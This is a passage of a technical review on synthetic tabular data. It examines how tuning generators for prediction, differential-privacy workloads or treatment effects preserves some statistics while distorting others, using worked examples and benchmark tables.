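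The tuning did not ruin the correlations. On a scale where 1 means that synthetic correlations match the real ones, ReTabSyn averaged 0.83, the best of the seven generators, while plain GReaT averaged 0.74. Some of that gain may come from the enlarged training file, which plain GReaT did not have. An experiment on one data set, Wilt, separates the ingredients:

| Version | AUROC | Correlation similarity | Coverage of the real data |
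|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged file, no pairs | 0.815 | 0.851 | 0.420 |
| Only feature pairs | 0.821 | 0.888 | 0.493 |
| Default mix | 0.841 | 0.880 | 0.471 |
| Only outcome pairs | 0.843 | 0.862 | 0.448 |

Each shift towards outcome pairs improves prediction and reduces correlation similarity. The trade-off is worse at the last step, from the default mix to outcome pairs alone, which gains 0.002 in AUROC and loses 0.018 in correlation similarity. Outcome pairs alone still gave slightly higher correlation similarity than no pairs at all, so tuning for prediction reduced fidelity only relative to tuning for something broader. These results come from a table with six columns, and the differences are small. The paper also describes the default inconsistently, as 70% outcome pairs in the method description and as a 50/50 mix in the discussion of this experiment.

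Besides prediction and correlations, Lin and colleagues tested marginal distributions, coverage, resistance to privacy attacks and numerical outcomes. ReTabSyn did worst on numerical outcomes. For insurance charges, models trained on its output explained 23% of the variation, compared with 71% for models trained on real data.

They also tested three logical rules on census data, using training pairs in which one row was altered to break a rule rather than to change the outcome. ReTabSyn never broke a rule, while other generators did so in 1% to 3% of rows. One rule was that a widowed person must be female. Applied literally, this rule removes every widower from the data, so a researcher using it to study bereavement would wrongly conclude that only women lose a spouse.

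They did not test differences between subgroups, regression coefficients or confidence intervals. They also did not estimate a treatment effect, which the hospital generator failed to preserve.

### Reusing the file for another question

Suppose a developer tunes a generator to predict income from the other columns, and a sociologist later uses the file to ask whether graduates work longer hours. Here are 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic people:

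| Degree | Long hours | Chance of high income | Real people | Synthetic people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 400 | 100 |
| Yes | No | 60% | 100 | 400 |
| No | Yes | 40% | 100 | 400 |
| No | No | 10% | 400 | 100 |

The generator reproduces P(y | X) exactly. A flexible classifier trained on either file learns the same four chances, predicts a high income for graduates, and classifies 84% of the real people correctly, so the TSTR score is as good as it can be. The marginal distributions are also correct, since half of each file has a degree, half works long hours and half has a high income.

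But 80% of graduates in the real data work long hours, compared with 20% of other people, and these figures are reversed in the synthetic data. The correlation between degree and hours is 0.6 in the real data and −0.6 in the synthetic data. Even the link between degree and income is weaker. Graduates are 68 percentage points more likely than others to have a high income in the real data, but only 32 points more likely in the synthetic data, because the gap depends on how many graduates work long hours.

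As with the hospital file, TSTR detects none of this. Synthetic rows affect the score only through the rule the classifier learns from them, and that rule is tested on real people, whose degrees and hours occur in the right combinations.

A complete reversal is an extreme case, but in practice, too, prediction scores are only weakly linked to how well synthetic data preserve other relationships. *TabStruct* (Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2026) compared 13 generators on 29 data sets. For six of the data sets, experts had confirmed which columns influence which. The researchers used this to list which pairs of columns should be unrelated once certain others are fixed and which should still be related, then checked whether each generator's output matched.

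Generators' prediction scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with how well they preserved relationships involving the outcome, but only 0.14 with how well they preserved the structure of the whole table. SMOTE, a simple method that interpolates between neighbouring real rows, scored 0.92 for prediction and 0.30 for overall structure, while TabDDPM, a diffusion model, scored 0.29 and 0.69. None of these generators had a prediction reward, so the comparison shows how little a good prediction score implies about the rest of a table, but not how much damage a reward does.

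Jiang and colleagues propose predicting each column in turn, dividing the score from synthetic training data by the score from real training data, and averaging the ratios. In the income example, a classifier that predicts hours from degree and income is correct for 80% of real people when trained on the real data and 20% when trained on the synthetic data. The average ratio over all three columns is about 0.5, while the ratio for income alone is 1. In their benchmark, this average had a rank correlation of 0.84 with overall structure, an empirical finding for which they offer no proof.

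### Is poor fidelity a good sign?

In *StructSynth*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) defend a generator that predicts well but has poor fidelity. StructSynth does not use a reward. It asks a commercial language model, GPT-4o mini, to draw a graph of which columns depend on which, using measured associations as evidence. The language model then writes each synthetic row, filling in each column only after the columns it depends on.

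The researchers used each of 14 generators to produce 1,000 synthetic rows from 100 real ones, then trained a classifier or regression model on the real and synthetic rows together. StructSynth ranked first for prediction on all six data sets, but its average rank was 9.50 on statistical fidelity, a measure of how closely the relationships between pairs of columns match those in the real data.

Liu and colleagues reply in an appendix that high pairwise fidelity can be a sign of overfitting. Their example is GReaT, which ranked second on fidelity by nearly copying the real data. For 90% of its synthetic rows, the nearest real row was from the training set, whereas a generator that had memorised nothing would score about 50%. They add that a classifier relies on conditional relationships, which StructSynth aims to preserve.

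The point about GReaT is sound, but another of their experiments weakens the general argument. They replaced the language model with a simple statistical sampler that used the same graph. On the census data, this version had much better fidelity than StructSynth (an error of 48.9 compared with 57.6), and its memorisation score was 50.02%, almost exactly the ideal. So good pairwise fidelity did not require copying. This version predicted worse, with an AUROC of 0.812 compared with 0.856, which confirms that better fidelity can come with worse prediction.

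The appeal to conditional relationships also has a limit, because the conditional distributions in a graph together determine the joint distribution. If the graph and all its conditional distributions were right, the pairwise relationships would be right too, so a large pairwise error means that something in the graph or its distributions is wrong. A classifier may not need the part that is wrong, but the sociologist who asks about degrees and hours may.

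### Other rewards

Developers can also reward qualities other than prediction. *SynRL* (2024) tunes a CTGAN or TVAE towards the features of a clinical trial that a user cares about, such as deaths and adverse events. *Causal-Aware Generative Adversarial Networks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a generator when the causal graph estimated from its output matches the one estimated from the real data.

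A generator rewarded narrowly for prediction can reproduce correlations poorly. *Utility-Driven Tabular Data Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that adding TabSynRL's synthetic rows to real ones gave the best average rank for prediction (2.00) among seven generators and the real data alone. TabSynRL's average rank for similarity of correlations was 5.40. On German credit data its similarity was 0.66, while a fresh comparison of real data with real data gave 0.89. The gains in prediction were modest, at most 0.03 in AUROC over real data alone. The researchers conclude that better fidelity alone does not explain the gain.

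*TabRSI* (Long, Afonja and colleagues, 2026) rewards resemblance to real data instead. In each round, the generator writes two batches of rows. A discriminator learns to tell the first batch from real records and then scores the second, giving the highest reward to rows whose origin it can't determine. The generator learns to write more rows like the high-scoring ones, and the next round starts with a new discriminator, since the old one has learned to detect only the old generator's mistakes. Across five data sets, the similarity of individual columns to the real data rose from 86.9 to 95.5 out of 100, and the share of synthetic rows that fall in typical regions of the real data rose from 83.4 to 96.7. Coverage of the real data improved much less, from 47.1 to 50.9.

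Long and colleagues warn that a higher reward does not always mean better fidelity or better prediction. They also point out that every record can look reasonable while the file as a whole has the wrong relationships. In the synthetic income file, for example, no single row showing a graduate with short hours is suspicious, because such people exist, but there are too many of these rows. A reward for individual rows can correct this only indirectly, through a discriminator that detects the excess.

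### What a few hundred rows can support

The best defence of tuning for prediction is that matching the full distribution may be impossible. In a table with 20 yes/no columns, 300 rows leave nearly all of the possible combinations empty. Xu and colleagues call matching the full distribution often intractable when real data are limited. Lin and colleagues cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one shouldn't solve a harder problem on the way to an easier one. Their results support this argument. On small samples, the untuned generators reproduced correlations less accurately than ReTabSyn, so someone who refused the tuned file would often have received a worse one.

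However, most other analyses don't need the full joint distribution either. The sociologist needs one correlation, and 300 rows are enough to estimate a correlation near zero with a standard error of about 0.06. The same rows give about the same precision for each of the 190 correlations among 20 columns. Having so few rows explains why a generator can't reproduce every combination of values, but it doesn't justify a large error in the relationship between two columns.

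The defence therefore fully holds for a developer who adds synthetic rows to their own training set and then deletes them, because nobody will run another analysis on those rows. If other people will use the file, the Wilt experiment suggests that a developer can tune partly for relationships between features and lose about 0.002 in AUROC.

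## Tuning to a list of statistics under a privacy limit

The developers described so far could choose how narrowly to tune their synthetic data. Differential privacy removes much of that freedom, because each statistic the data reproduce accurately uses up part of the privacy limit.

The definition applies to the procedure that turns real records into a release, which must involve chance. Take two files, D and D′, that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs. The procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such files and sets,

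Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that no output is much more likely with someone's real record than with a different one. The term δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, such as one in a billion.

In the hospital file, 600 of the 1,200 patients recovered. Someone who knows every patient's outcome but one could work out the last patient's outcome from the exact total. If the hospital adds random noise to the total, drawn from a Laplace distribution with an average size of 1/ε, then at ε = 1 the published total is off by one patient on average. Any given total is at most 2.7 times as likely if the last patient recovered as if they did not, so someone who thought both outcomes equally likely could become at most 73% sure of that patient's outcome. This limit is 53% at ε = 0.1 and above 99% at ε = 5.

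### Why the budget forces a choice

One noisy total does little harm, but privacy losses add up over everything the hospital publishes. A common accounting method gives each release a total budget, ρ, and charges 1/(2σ²) for a table of counts whose cells each receive normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. A whole table costs no more than a single cell, because each patient falls into only one cell. Publishing k tables within the budget therefore requires

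σ = √(k / 2ρ)

The table below applies this to a file of 1,200 patients and 20 yes/no columns. The privacy budget is ρ = 0.01, which satisfies ε = 1 with δ at one in a billion.

| Published tables | Number of tables | Noise per cell (σ) | Average patients per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of columns | 1 | 7 | 300 |
| Every pair that includes recovery | 19 | 31 | 300 |
| Every pair | 190 | 97 | 300 |
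| Every triple | 1,140 | 239 | 150 |

With one table the noise hardly matters, but with all triples it is larger than the average count. The noise depends on the number of tables but not on the size of the file, so in a file of 1.2 million patients even the noise in the last row would be harmless. A cell of ten patients receives as much noise as a cell of 300, so the counts for small groups are distorted most in proportion to their size.

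Calculations on the noisy tables don't weaken the privacy guarantee any further. A generator can therefore measure some tables with noise, fit a model to them and draw any number of records. Privacy researchers call the tables *marginals*, even when they cover two or three columns. The *workload* is their term for the list of tables that the synthetic data should reproduce well.

### How AIM spends the budget

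The best-known method for this is AIM, the "adaptive and iterative mechanism" that McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022) introduced in *AIM*. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) still uses it as one of two representative private generators. The user supplies a workload of k tables and gives each a weight cᵢ. AIM tries to minimise the workload error,

Error(D, D̂) = 1/(k·|D|) · Σ cᵢ ‖Mᵢ(D) − Mᵢ(D̂)‖₁

Here D is the real file, |D| is the number of people in it and D̂ is the synthetic file. Mᵢ is the i-th table, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between its cells in the two files. For one table of weight 1, the error is 0 if all the counts match and 2 if the two files have no occupied cell in common.

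1. AIM measures each column in the workload on its own, with noise, and starts from a model in which all columns are independent.
2. It scores the candidates, which are the listed tables and any smaller tables they contain. The score is w · (E − 0.8·σ·n), where E is the total difference between the real table and the model's version, and n is the number of cells. The term 0.8·σ·n is the error that noise would add, so the bracket is the expected improvement. The factor w is larger for tables that overlap more with the workload.
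3. It draws one table at random, with much better odds for high scores, since always taking the top score could reveal something about a person. The choices use 10% of the budget and the measurements 90%.
4. It measures the chosen table with noise.
5. It refits a graphical model to all the noisy tables so far. Such a model links columns that appear in the same measured table. It treats columns without a direct link as independent once the columns between them are fixed.
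6. If the refit changed little, it halves the noise for the next round, which then costs four times as much.
7. It repeats steps 2 to 6 until the budget is gone, and then samples records from the model.

AIM also skips any table that would make the model too large for a memory limit, 80 MB by default.

### A pair missing from the list

Take the 1,000 real people from the income example, where each yes/no column splits them in half. A developer interested in income lists two pairs, degree with income and hours with income. Leaving out the noise, the counts are:

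| People with both | Real data | AIM's starting model | AIM's final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree and high income | 420 | 250 | 420 |
| Long hours and high income | 400 | 250 | 400 |
| Degree and long hours | 400 | 250 | 352 |

In the starting model, the degree–income table has a total difference of 680 and the hours–income table has one of 600. AIM will probably measure the first and then the second, after which both match. The degree–hours table is never a candidate for measurement because it is not part of anything on the list.

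The final model assumes that degree and hours are unrelated among people with the same income. Of the 500 high earners, 84% have a degree and 80% work long hours, so the model puts 500 × 0.84 × 0.80 = 336 people in both groups. Of the 500 low earners, it puts 500 × 0.16 × 0.20 = 16 in both, for a total of 352. The correlation between degree and hours falls from 0.60 to 0.41.

That figure is the product of the two measured correlations, 0.68 and 0.60, and the same rule holds whenever the linking column has only two values. If the linking column had been unrelated to hours, the model would have shown no association between degree and hours. The model can also produce a false association. If degree and hours were really unrelated, and each raised the chance of a high income by 40 percentage points, the model would give them a correlation of 0.16.

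The loss also affects analyses of income. Among people with the same education, those who work long hours are 30 percentage points more likely to have a high income in the real data and 39 points more likely in the synthetic data. A classifier's accuracy would stay at 84%. The workload error is zero, but the same formula gives 0.19 for the missing pair.

With a larger privacy budget, AIM would measure the two listed tables more precisely, but the correlation between degree and hours would stay at 0.41.

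An unlisted pair loses less of its association when the measured columns account for more of it. McKenna and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, a file with three perfectly correlated columns, where any two pair tables determine the third.

### What theory rules out

A better algorithm could not remove the need to choose which statistics to keep accurate. Dinur and Nissim showed that accurate answers to too many questions of a certain type let an attacker reconstruct most of a database. From this result, Li and Miklau (2018), in *Optimal error of query sets under the differentially-private matrix mechanism*, conclude that to be accurate for a specific class of questions, private synthetic data may have to sacrifice accuracy on others.

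They also advise analysts to list every question of interest, even those whose answers could be calculated from others. For example, analysts could find the number of male students by subtracting the number of female students from the total, but if both counts have independent noise of the same size, the result has about 1.4 times as much noise.

Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) give similar warnings in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a practical guide. People may be able to use synthetic data to answer questions they think of later, but generally with no guarantee of how accurate the answers will be. Even an error-free fitting step cannot recover a pattern that the noisy measurements missed.

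Despite these warnings, one private synthetic file can accurately answer a very long list of questions if the original data covers enough people. *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data* (Ullman and Vadhan, 2020) describes an earlier result by Blum and colleagues, who found a private method that is accurate for any chosen set of yes/no counting questions. The method's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions and shrinks with the cube root of the number of people. But its running time grows exponentially with the number of columns, and 100 yes/no columns have about 10³⁰ possible combinations.

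Ullman and Vadhan proved that this obstacle is serious even for a modest list, such as all pair tables. If one-way functions exist, as most of modern cryptography assumes, no private algorithm with a practical (polynomial) running time can produce synthetic data that approximately preserve these tables for every possible file.

The proof uses a file in which each row holds a message, its digital signature, and a coded proof that the signature is valid, which someone can check by reading a few positions at a time. Synthetic rows that pass most of these small checks must contain a validly signed message. Either the algorithm copied that message from the real file, which breaks privacy, or it forged a signature, which the cryptography prevents.

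The theorem has two limits:

- It concerns the worst case. Ordinary health or census files are not built from digital signatures, and *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points to special cases with efficient methods, such as the hierarchical counts of the US Census.
- It applies only to synthetic records. Anyone can publish all the pair tables privately by adding noise to each number, which is easy to compute. A researcher who needs only those tables may therefore be better off with the tables.

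When synthetic data have the broadest possible goal, the number of people limits their accuracy. Ponomareva and colleagues report that data meant to answer every smooth question about d numerical columns have an error of about 1/n^(1/d) for n people. Ignoring constants, and with each column scaled from 0 to 1, the error for a million people is 0.001 with two columns and 0.5 with 20.

### Measured errors outside the list

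Researchers have rarely measured how accurately private generators reproduce tables they were not tuned to. McKenna and colleagues tested AIM on six data sets with three kinds of workload, and each time scored the output on the workload they had given it. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) used AIM to release health data from wearable devices and surveys, and checked tables of variable pairs because AIM targets pairs by default. On the wearable data, the error on those pairs was 1.806 at ε = 5 and 1.794 at ε = 50. The much weaker privacy limit hardly reduced the error, so most of the error probably did not come from the noise added for privacy.

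AIM can give an upper limit on the error of each listed table without using more of the privacy budget. In one test at ε = 10, every limit held, but the limits were loose, with a median of 4.4 times the true error for tables that AIM had measured and 8.3 times for listed tables that it had not. McKenna and colleagues offer no guarantee for tables outside the list.

The closest evidence comes from generators that fit different statistics. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared eight of them in *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis*, scoring each on prediction as well as on tables. The prediction score, F1, is a TSTR average over four types of classifier, and 1 is perfect. The pair error is roughly the share of records that would have to change for an average pair table to match the test data. These results are for ε = 1:

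| Training data | F1, Bank | Pair error, Bank | F1, ACSemploy | Pair error, ACSemploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| PrivSyn | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| DP-MERF | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Real data | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

PrivSyn chooses pair tables and then adjusts the records to fit them one table at a time. On the Bank data, its pair tables were almost as good as AIM's, but classifiers trained on its data were far worse. Their score was 0.47 at every privacy level from ε = 0.2 to ε = 5, so noise is an unlikely cause. Chen and colleagues think that PrivSyn's adjustments don't account for how the tables fit together.

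DP-MERF, a neural generator, has the opposite weakness. For categorical columns, it fits only their relationship with the outcome, much like the two-pair workload in the income example. On ACSemploy, classifiers trained on its synthetic data kept most of their predictive power, but its pair error was 17 times that of real data. Part of that error comes from DP-MERF's crude approximation of numerical columns rather than from its narrow target.

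AIM's good results may partly reflect the choice of test files. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Chen, Gong and Wang, 2025) points out that most pairs of columns in the usual benchmarks are only weakly associated. The average association is 0.05 in the Adult census file and 0.03 in the Bank file, where 0 means unrelated. AIM's assumption that unlinked columns are conditionally independent does little harm when associations are this weak.

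The average was 0.09 in a file of body sensor readings and 0.17 in their simulated dense data. Such files need many more measured tables, and the graphical model soon becomes too large. In one of their examples, with 100 possible values per column, a few extra links raise the largest block of the model from a million cells to ten billion. Their generator, MargNet, instead fits a neural network to the noisy tables, and it gave the best results on the dense data in most settings.

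### Listing every pair

One response is to broaden the workload. Fuentes, Mullins and colleagues (2024) note in *Joint Selection* that it can include all tables of up to three columns. In the income example, adding the third pair would have restored the correlation of 0.60.

Ferrando and Sheldon (2024), in *Private Regression via Data-Dependent Sufficient Statistic Perturbation*, show that a full set of private pair tables supports every ordinary linear regression and a close approximation to logistic regression. Keret and Shojaie's Gram matrix also supports every ordinary linear regression, but without a privacy guarantee. In Ferrando and Sheldon's experiments, linear regressions on pair tables from AIM gave better results than a leading method that adds noise directly to the regression's own statistics.

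According to the simple formula, covering all 190 pairs of columns in a 20-column file, instead of the 19 that include the outcome, multiplies the noise in each cell by 3.2, and covering all triples multiplies it by 7.7. AIM adds less noise than this because it measures only the tables that its model gets wrong.

McKenna and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of the real price. They compared AIM with PrivMRF, a similar generator that ignores the workload:

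| Workload | PrivMRF's error as a multiple of AIM's (average) |
|---|---|
| All triples | 1.3 |
| All triples that include a target column | 1.4 |
| 256 triples concentrated on a few columns | 2.0 |

When the list contains all triples, it gives AIM little guidance, so the factor of 1.3 mostly reflects AIM's other advantages. The remaining factor of about 1.1 to 1.5 comes from tuning to the list. Some differences are much larger than the average, and in the most extreme case PrivMRF's error was 5.7 times AIM's. For a large file, though, using a broad workload seems to reduce the accuracy of the target analysis only a little compared with what it preserves for other users.

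Public data can further reduce the accuracy lost to the privacy limit. Fuentes and colleagues let the generator take some tables from a similar public file, which uses none of the measurement budget but introduces bias if the two populations differ. For each table, the generator privately selects the source that is likely to be more accurate.

Even a workload of all pairs leaves out interactions, as the Gram matrix does, because they need triples. Adjusting for several characteristics without assuming a simple formula needs even larger tables. Computing time is also a constraint. With all triples of a 15-column file of fire department records as the workload, AIM took nine hours under its default memory limit. Raising the limit 16-fold extended the run to seven days and reduced the error by only 13%.

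## Tuning to a treatment effect

To estimate a drug's effect, an analyst compares treated and untreated people who are otherwise alike, which involves many columns at once. Synthetic data that accurately reproduces tables of two or three columns won't necessarily give an accurate estimate, so some developers tune the generator to reproduce the effect.

The usual target is the average treatment effect (ATE), the difference in mean outcome between treating everyone and treating no one. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the same difference among people with given characteristics. The propensity, π, is the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. In the hospital file, the ATE is 25 percentage points, and the propensity is one third for patients under 65 and two thirds for the rest.

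### How generators lose the effect

*Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference* traces the problem to how prediction errors add up. Take a group of people with the same characteristics, whose average outcome is m and whose treatment effect is τ. The treated members average m + (1 − π)τ and the untreated ones m − πτ. If a model gets m wrong by Δm and τ wrong by Δτ, its error is Δm + (1 − π)Δτ for the treated and Δm − πΔτ for the untreated. Squaring these errors and averaging them over the group gives

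average squared error = Δm² + π(1 − π) · Δτ²

An error in the average outcome has full weight, while an error in the treatment effect has a weight of only π(1 − π), where π is the share of the group that receives the treatment. This weight is at most 0.25, when half the group receives the treatment, and is 0.0475 when 5% do.

Suppose that half of all patients recover and that a drug raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points. The table compares a model that includes the correct drug effect with one that ignores the drug.

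| Share treated | Weight | Squared error, right effect | Squared error, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.2475 | 0.2500 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.2495 | 0.2500 |

Losing the whole effect raises the error by 1% in the first row and by 0.2% in the second. Generators that model entire rows of data give the effect even less weight. If a row has 20 characteristics and one outcome, all weighted equally, the outcome supplies only 1/21 of the training loss, and a slightly better copy of the characteristics can make up for a worse copy of the outcome.

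The same work tested this on 1,000 simulated patients with six characteristics and a randomly assigned treatment. Classifiers trained on GReaT's output predicted real outcomes well. The true ATE was 0.4183, but the synthetic records gave 0.4751 (14% too high) with inverse propensity weighting (IPW), which weights each patient by one over the probability of the treatment they received. Targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE), which uses the propensity to correct a model of the outcome, gave 0.5096 (22% too high). Because the treatment was random, a shortage of treated or untreated patients in some groups can't explain the error.

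### A small distance and a large error

Making the synthetic data resemble the real data more closely does not necessarily solve the problem. Tao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distributional Fidelity*, prove this with a pair of populations. In the real one, a share ε of people receive a drug that does nothing. The synthetic one is identical except that the drug raises the outcome by Δ. The total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, is

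ε · [2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1] ≤ ε

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 1% of people receive the drug and Δ is one standard deviation, the distance is 0.004. An analyst would find a large effect that does not exist, even though changing about four records in 1,000 would remove it. As ε shrinks, the distance goes to zero but the error in the estimated effect stays at Δ.

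When treatment is this rare, however, the real data may not give a precise estimate of the effect either. A file of 1,000 patients would contain only ten treated ones, so the standard error would be about 0.3σ. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not separate real from synthetic estimates if ε shrinks while the sample size stays fixed. The theorem matters more for large files. With 100,000 patients, the real data would give a standard error of about 0.03σ, while the estimate from the synthetic data could still be wrong by σ.

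Ordinary generators can fail even when half the patients receive the treatment. Tao and colleagues trained ten models of each of three types on simulated data with 30 characteristics and measured how far the estimated effect moved from the estimate on real data:

| True effect | CTGAN | TVAE | TabDDPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 4.81 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

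CTGAN's errors were about as large as the effects. TabDDPM, the diffusion model, was far better, so Tao and colleagues chose it for tuning.

### Penalising errors in the effect

Their method adds a penalty for a wrong ATE to TabDDPM's ordinary training loss. The ATE estimates come from CausalPFN, a pretrained network that takes a table of patients and returns a probability distribution for the ATE.

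1. CausalPFN estimates the ATE from the real data.
2. The developer trains TabDDPM in the ordinary way for 10,000 steps.
3. After that, at every hundredth step, the generator writes ten tables of about as many records as it is training on.
4. CausalPFN estimates the ATE from each table, and the program computes the distance between this distribution and the one from the real data.
5. The program adjusts the generator so that tables with a larger distance than the recent average become less likely and those with a smaller distance more likely.

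The last step needs only a score for each table, so the developer could replace CausalPFN with almost any other method of estimating effects. The table shows the main simulation results. The ATE error is the root mean squared difference from the known true effect, and the correlation error is the total difference between the real and synthetic correlations.

| Simulated effect | ATE error, ordinary | ATE error, penalised | Correlation error, ordinary | Correlation error, penalised |
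|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear outcome, effect −2 | 0.302 | 0.179 | 5.115 | 4.967 |
| Nonlinear outcome, effect 1 | 0.233 | 0.086 | 3.604 | 6.404 |
| Effect differs by group, average 1.55 | 0.136 | 0.081 | 2.629 | 3.070 |

In the nonlinear case, the penalty cut the ATE error by 63% but raised the correlation error by 78%. If the correlation error is the usual matrix norm over the 30 characteristics, a typical correlation was off by about 0.12 before the penalty and 0.22 after it. Someone using the penalised file to study how two characteristics are related could easily find a link that doesn't exist.

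In the linear case both errors improved, but the baseline was weak. The ordinary TabDDPM in this experiment trained for 20,000 steps and moved the estimated effect by 0.34, compared with 0.12 for the penalised version. In the earlier comparison, an ordinary TabDDPM trained for 50,000 steps on the same kind of data moved it by only 0.11. Longer training without a penalty may therefore have helped as much.

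Tao and colleagues also tried four other combinations of outcome and effect size. The penalised generator had the larger root mean squared error in three of them, though by only 0.002 in one. Each comparison rests on one trained model per method, so chance in training may explain some of the gains as well as the losses. In their theory, a stronger penalty never increases the expected discrepancy in the effect, provided that training finds the exact optimum.

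An example from the same work can be solved by hand and shows where the error goes. Suppose untreated people average 1 and treated people average 3, but the generator has a defect and always gives the untreated an average of 0. With half the people treated, the results are:

| | Real data | Ordinary training | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the untreated | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the treated | 3 | 3 | 2 |
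| Treatment effect | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall mean | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The penalty corrects the treatment effect without fixing the original defect. It makes the mean of the treated wrong too, which doubles the error in the overall mean.

### The same tool as trainer and judge

Tao and colleagues then used two medical data sets. The Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP) data combine the real characteristics of 747 children, some of whom received intensive early care, with simulated outcomes. The International Stroke Trial (IST) data cover 19,408 patients and are used to estimate aspirin's effect on a second stroke within 14 days. The ATE discrepancy below is the distance between CausalPFN's distributions for the real and synthetic data.

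| Generator | ATE discrepancy, IHDP | Correlation error, IHDP | ATE discrepancy, IST | Correlation error, IST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 0.133 | 0.430 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| TabDDPM with penalty | 0.097 | 0.466 | 0.004 | 0.359 |
| TabSyn | 0.056 | 0.486 | 0.005 | 0.268 |

The penalty reduced the discrepancy by 27% on IHDP and 23% on IST, and raised the correlation error by 8% and 19%, respectively. TabSyn, a different diffusion model without a penalty, had the smallest discrepancy on IHDP and was close to the penalized model on IST.

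The training penalty and the scores both came from CausalPFN. A generator trained this way could learn to produce tables on which CausalPFN gives the right estimate and other methods don't. The scores also compare CausalPFN's estimate on synthetic data with its own estimate on real data, so any error it makes on the real data becomes part of the target. The simulations are somewhat stronger evidence because the true effect is known, but their synthetic-data estimates also came from CausalPFN. Running IPW or TMLE on the same files would have tested whether the gain holds with other methods.

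*CausalWrap* (2026) leaves the generator unchanged and corrects its output, much as the shift for a single regression coefficient does. It bases the correction on partial knowledge of which variables cause which. In tests on simulated data and intensive-care records, it improved causal fidelity most when the generator's output clearly violated that knowledge, and it largely kept the data useful for ordinary purposes. The approach depends on the developer's causal knowledge being right.

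### Modelling the outcome separately

A hybrid generator avoids the diluted loss by giving the outcome a model of its own. The argument for it in *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference* starts from a bound. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the error in the ATE is at most twice the total variation distance between the real and synthetic mixes of characteristics, plus the average size of the error in the CATE. The bound contains no term for who received the treatment. The procedure follows from this:

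1. The developer trains a generator, such as GReaT or CTGAN, on the characteristics alone.
2. A separate model learns from the real data how the outcome depends on the characteristics and the treatment.
3. For each synthetic person, the program assigns a treatment, either with the propensity estimated from the real data or by a coin flip.
4. The outcome model supplies the outcome for that person and treatment.

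In the simulation with a true effect of 0.4183, the hybrid version with coin-flip treatment reduced the error for all four estimation methods. With IPW, the mean squared error fell from 0.0047 to 0.0004 for GReaT and from 0.1854 to 0.0114 for CTGAN. A mean squared error of 0.1854 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.43, larger than the effect itself. The gains were largest when the effect was complex or some kinds of patients rarely received one of the treatments. When the effect was simple, GReaT modelling whole rows sometimes did better than the hybrid. With TMLE, for example, its mean squared error was 0.0005, against 0.0037 for the hybrid. These errors are averages over only five repetitions.

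The recipe has a flaw for numerical outcomes. The program draws a yes/no outcome at random with the predicted probability, but for a numerical outcome the published algorithm writes the predicted average into the record, so everyone with the same characteristics and treatment has the same outcome. In the blood pressure survey, where readings vary around the group mean with a standard deviation of 10, every young person would have a reading of exactly 120 and none would have high blood pressure. The ATE would be right, but an analyst's standard errors would be far too small. Adding random scatter with the right spread would fix this.

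A prediction score can't detect the missing scatter. On ACTG 175, a trial of HIV treatments whose outcome is a count of certain immune cells, the hybrid reduced the TSTR error from 130 to 102 for GReaT and from 244 to 108 for CTGAN. The effect estimated with IPW also changed, from −3 on GReaT's records to −20 on the hybrid's. Nobody knows the true effect in this trial's population, so we can't tell from this comparison which estimate is closer.

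### Coin flips and real treatment decisions

A coin flip makes the synthetic file resemble a randomised trial. It also raises the weight π(1 − π) to 0.25 everywhere, and IPW becomes more stable because no patient receives an extreme weight. Here is what would happen to the hospital file if the characteristics and the outcome model were both perfect:

| | Real file | Coin-flip file |
|---|---|---|
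| Share treated, under 65 | 33% | 50% |
| Share treated, 65 or over | 67% | 50% |
| Recovery among the treated | 50% | 62.5% |
| Recovery among the untreated | 50% | 37.5% |
| Recovery gap between younger and older patients | 67 points | 75 points |
| ATE | 25 points | 25 points |

Even a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients now gives the correct ATE. But a researcher who used this file to find out whether doctors favour older patients for this drug would wrongly conclude that they don't. The relationship between age and recovery also changes, because it depends partly on who received the drug. A student who practised on the coin-flip file would conclude that there is no need to adjust for age, but skipping that adjustment on the real file would make the drug appear to have no effect.

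Amad, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data*, hold that a synthetic file must preserve treatment assignment. They give several reasons:

- Many methods of estimating effects use the propensity, so errors in it carry over to the estimates.
- Analysts use the propensity to choose between models of the CATE, and might choose differently on the synthetic data.
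- Some researchers study treatment decisions for their own sake.
- Doctors may avoid a drug in certain patients because it is dangerous for them. A file in which half of those patients receive it could encourage others to try it.

The first reason is a weak objection to assigning treatment by coin flip, because an analyst of the synthetic file would estimate the propensity from that file, where it is one half for everyone. The last reason is the most serious. If doctors almost never gave the drug to patients with kidney failure, the outcome model has to extrapolate the outcomes of treated kidney patients in a coin-flip file, and nothing in the file shows this.

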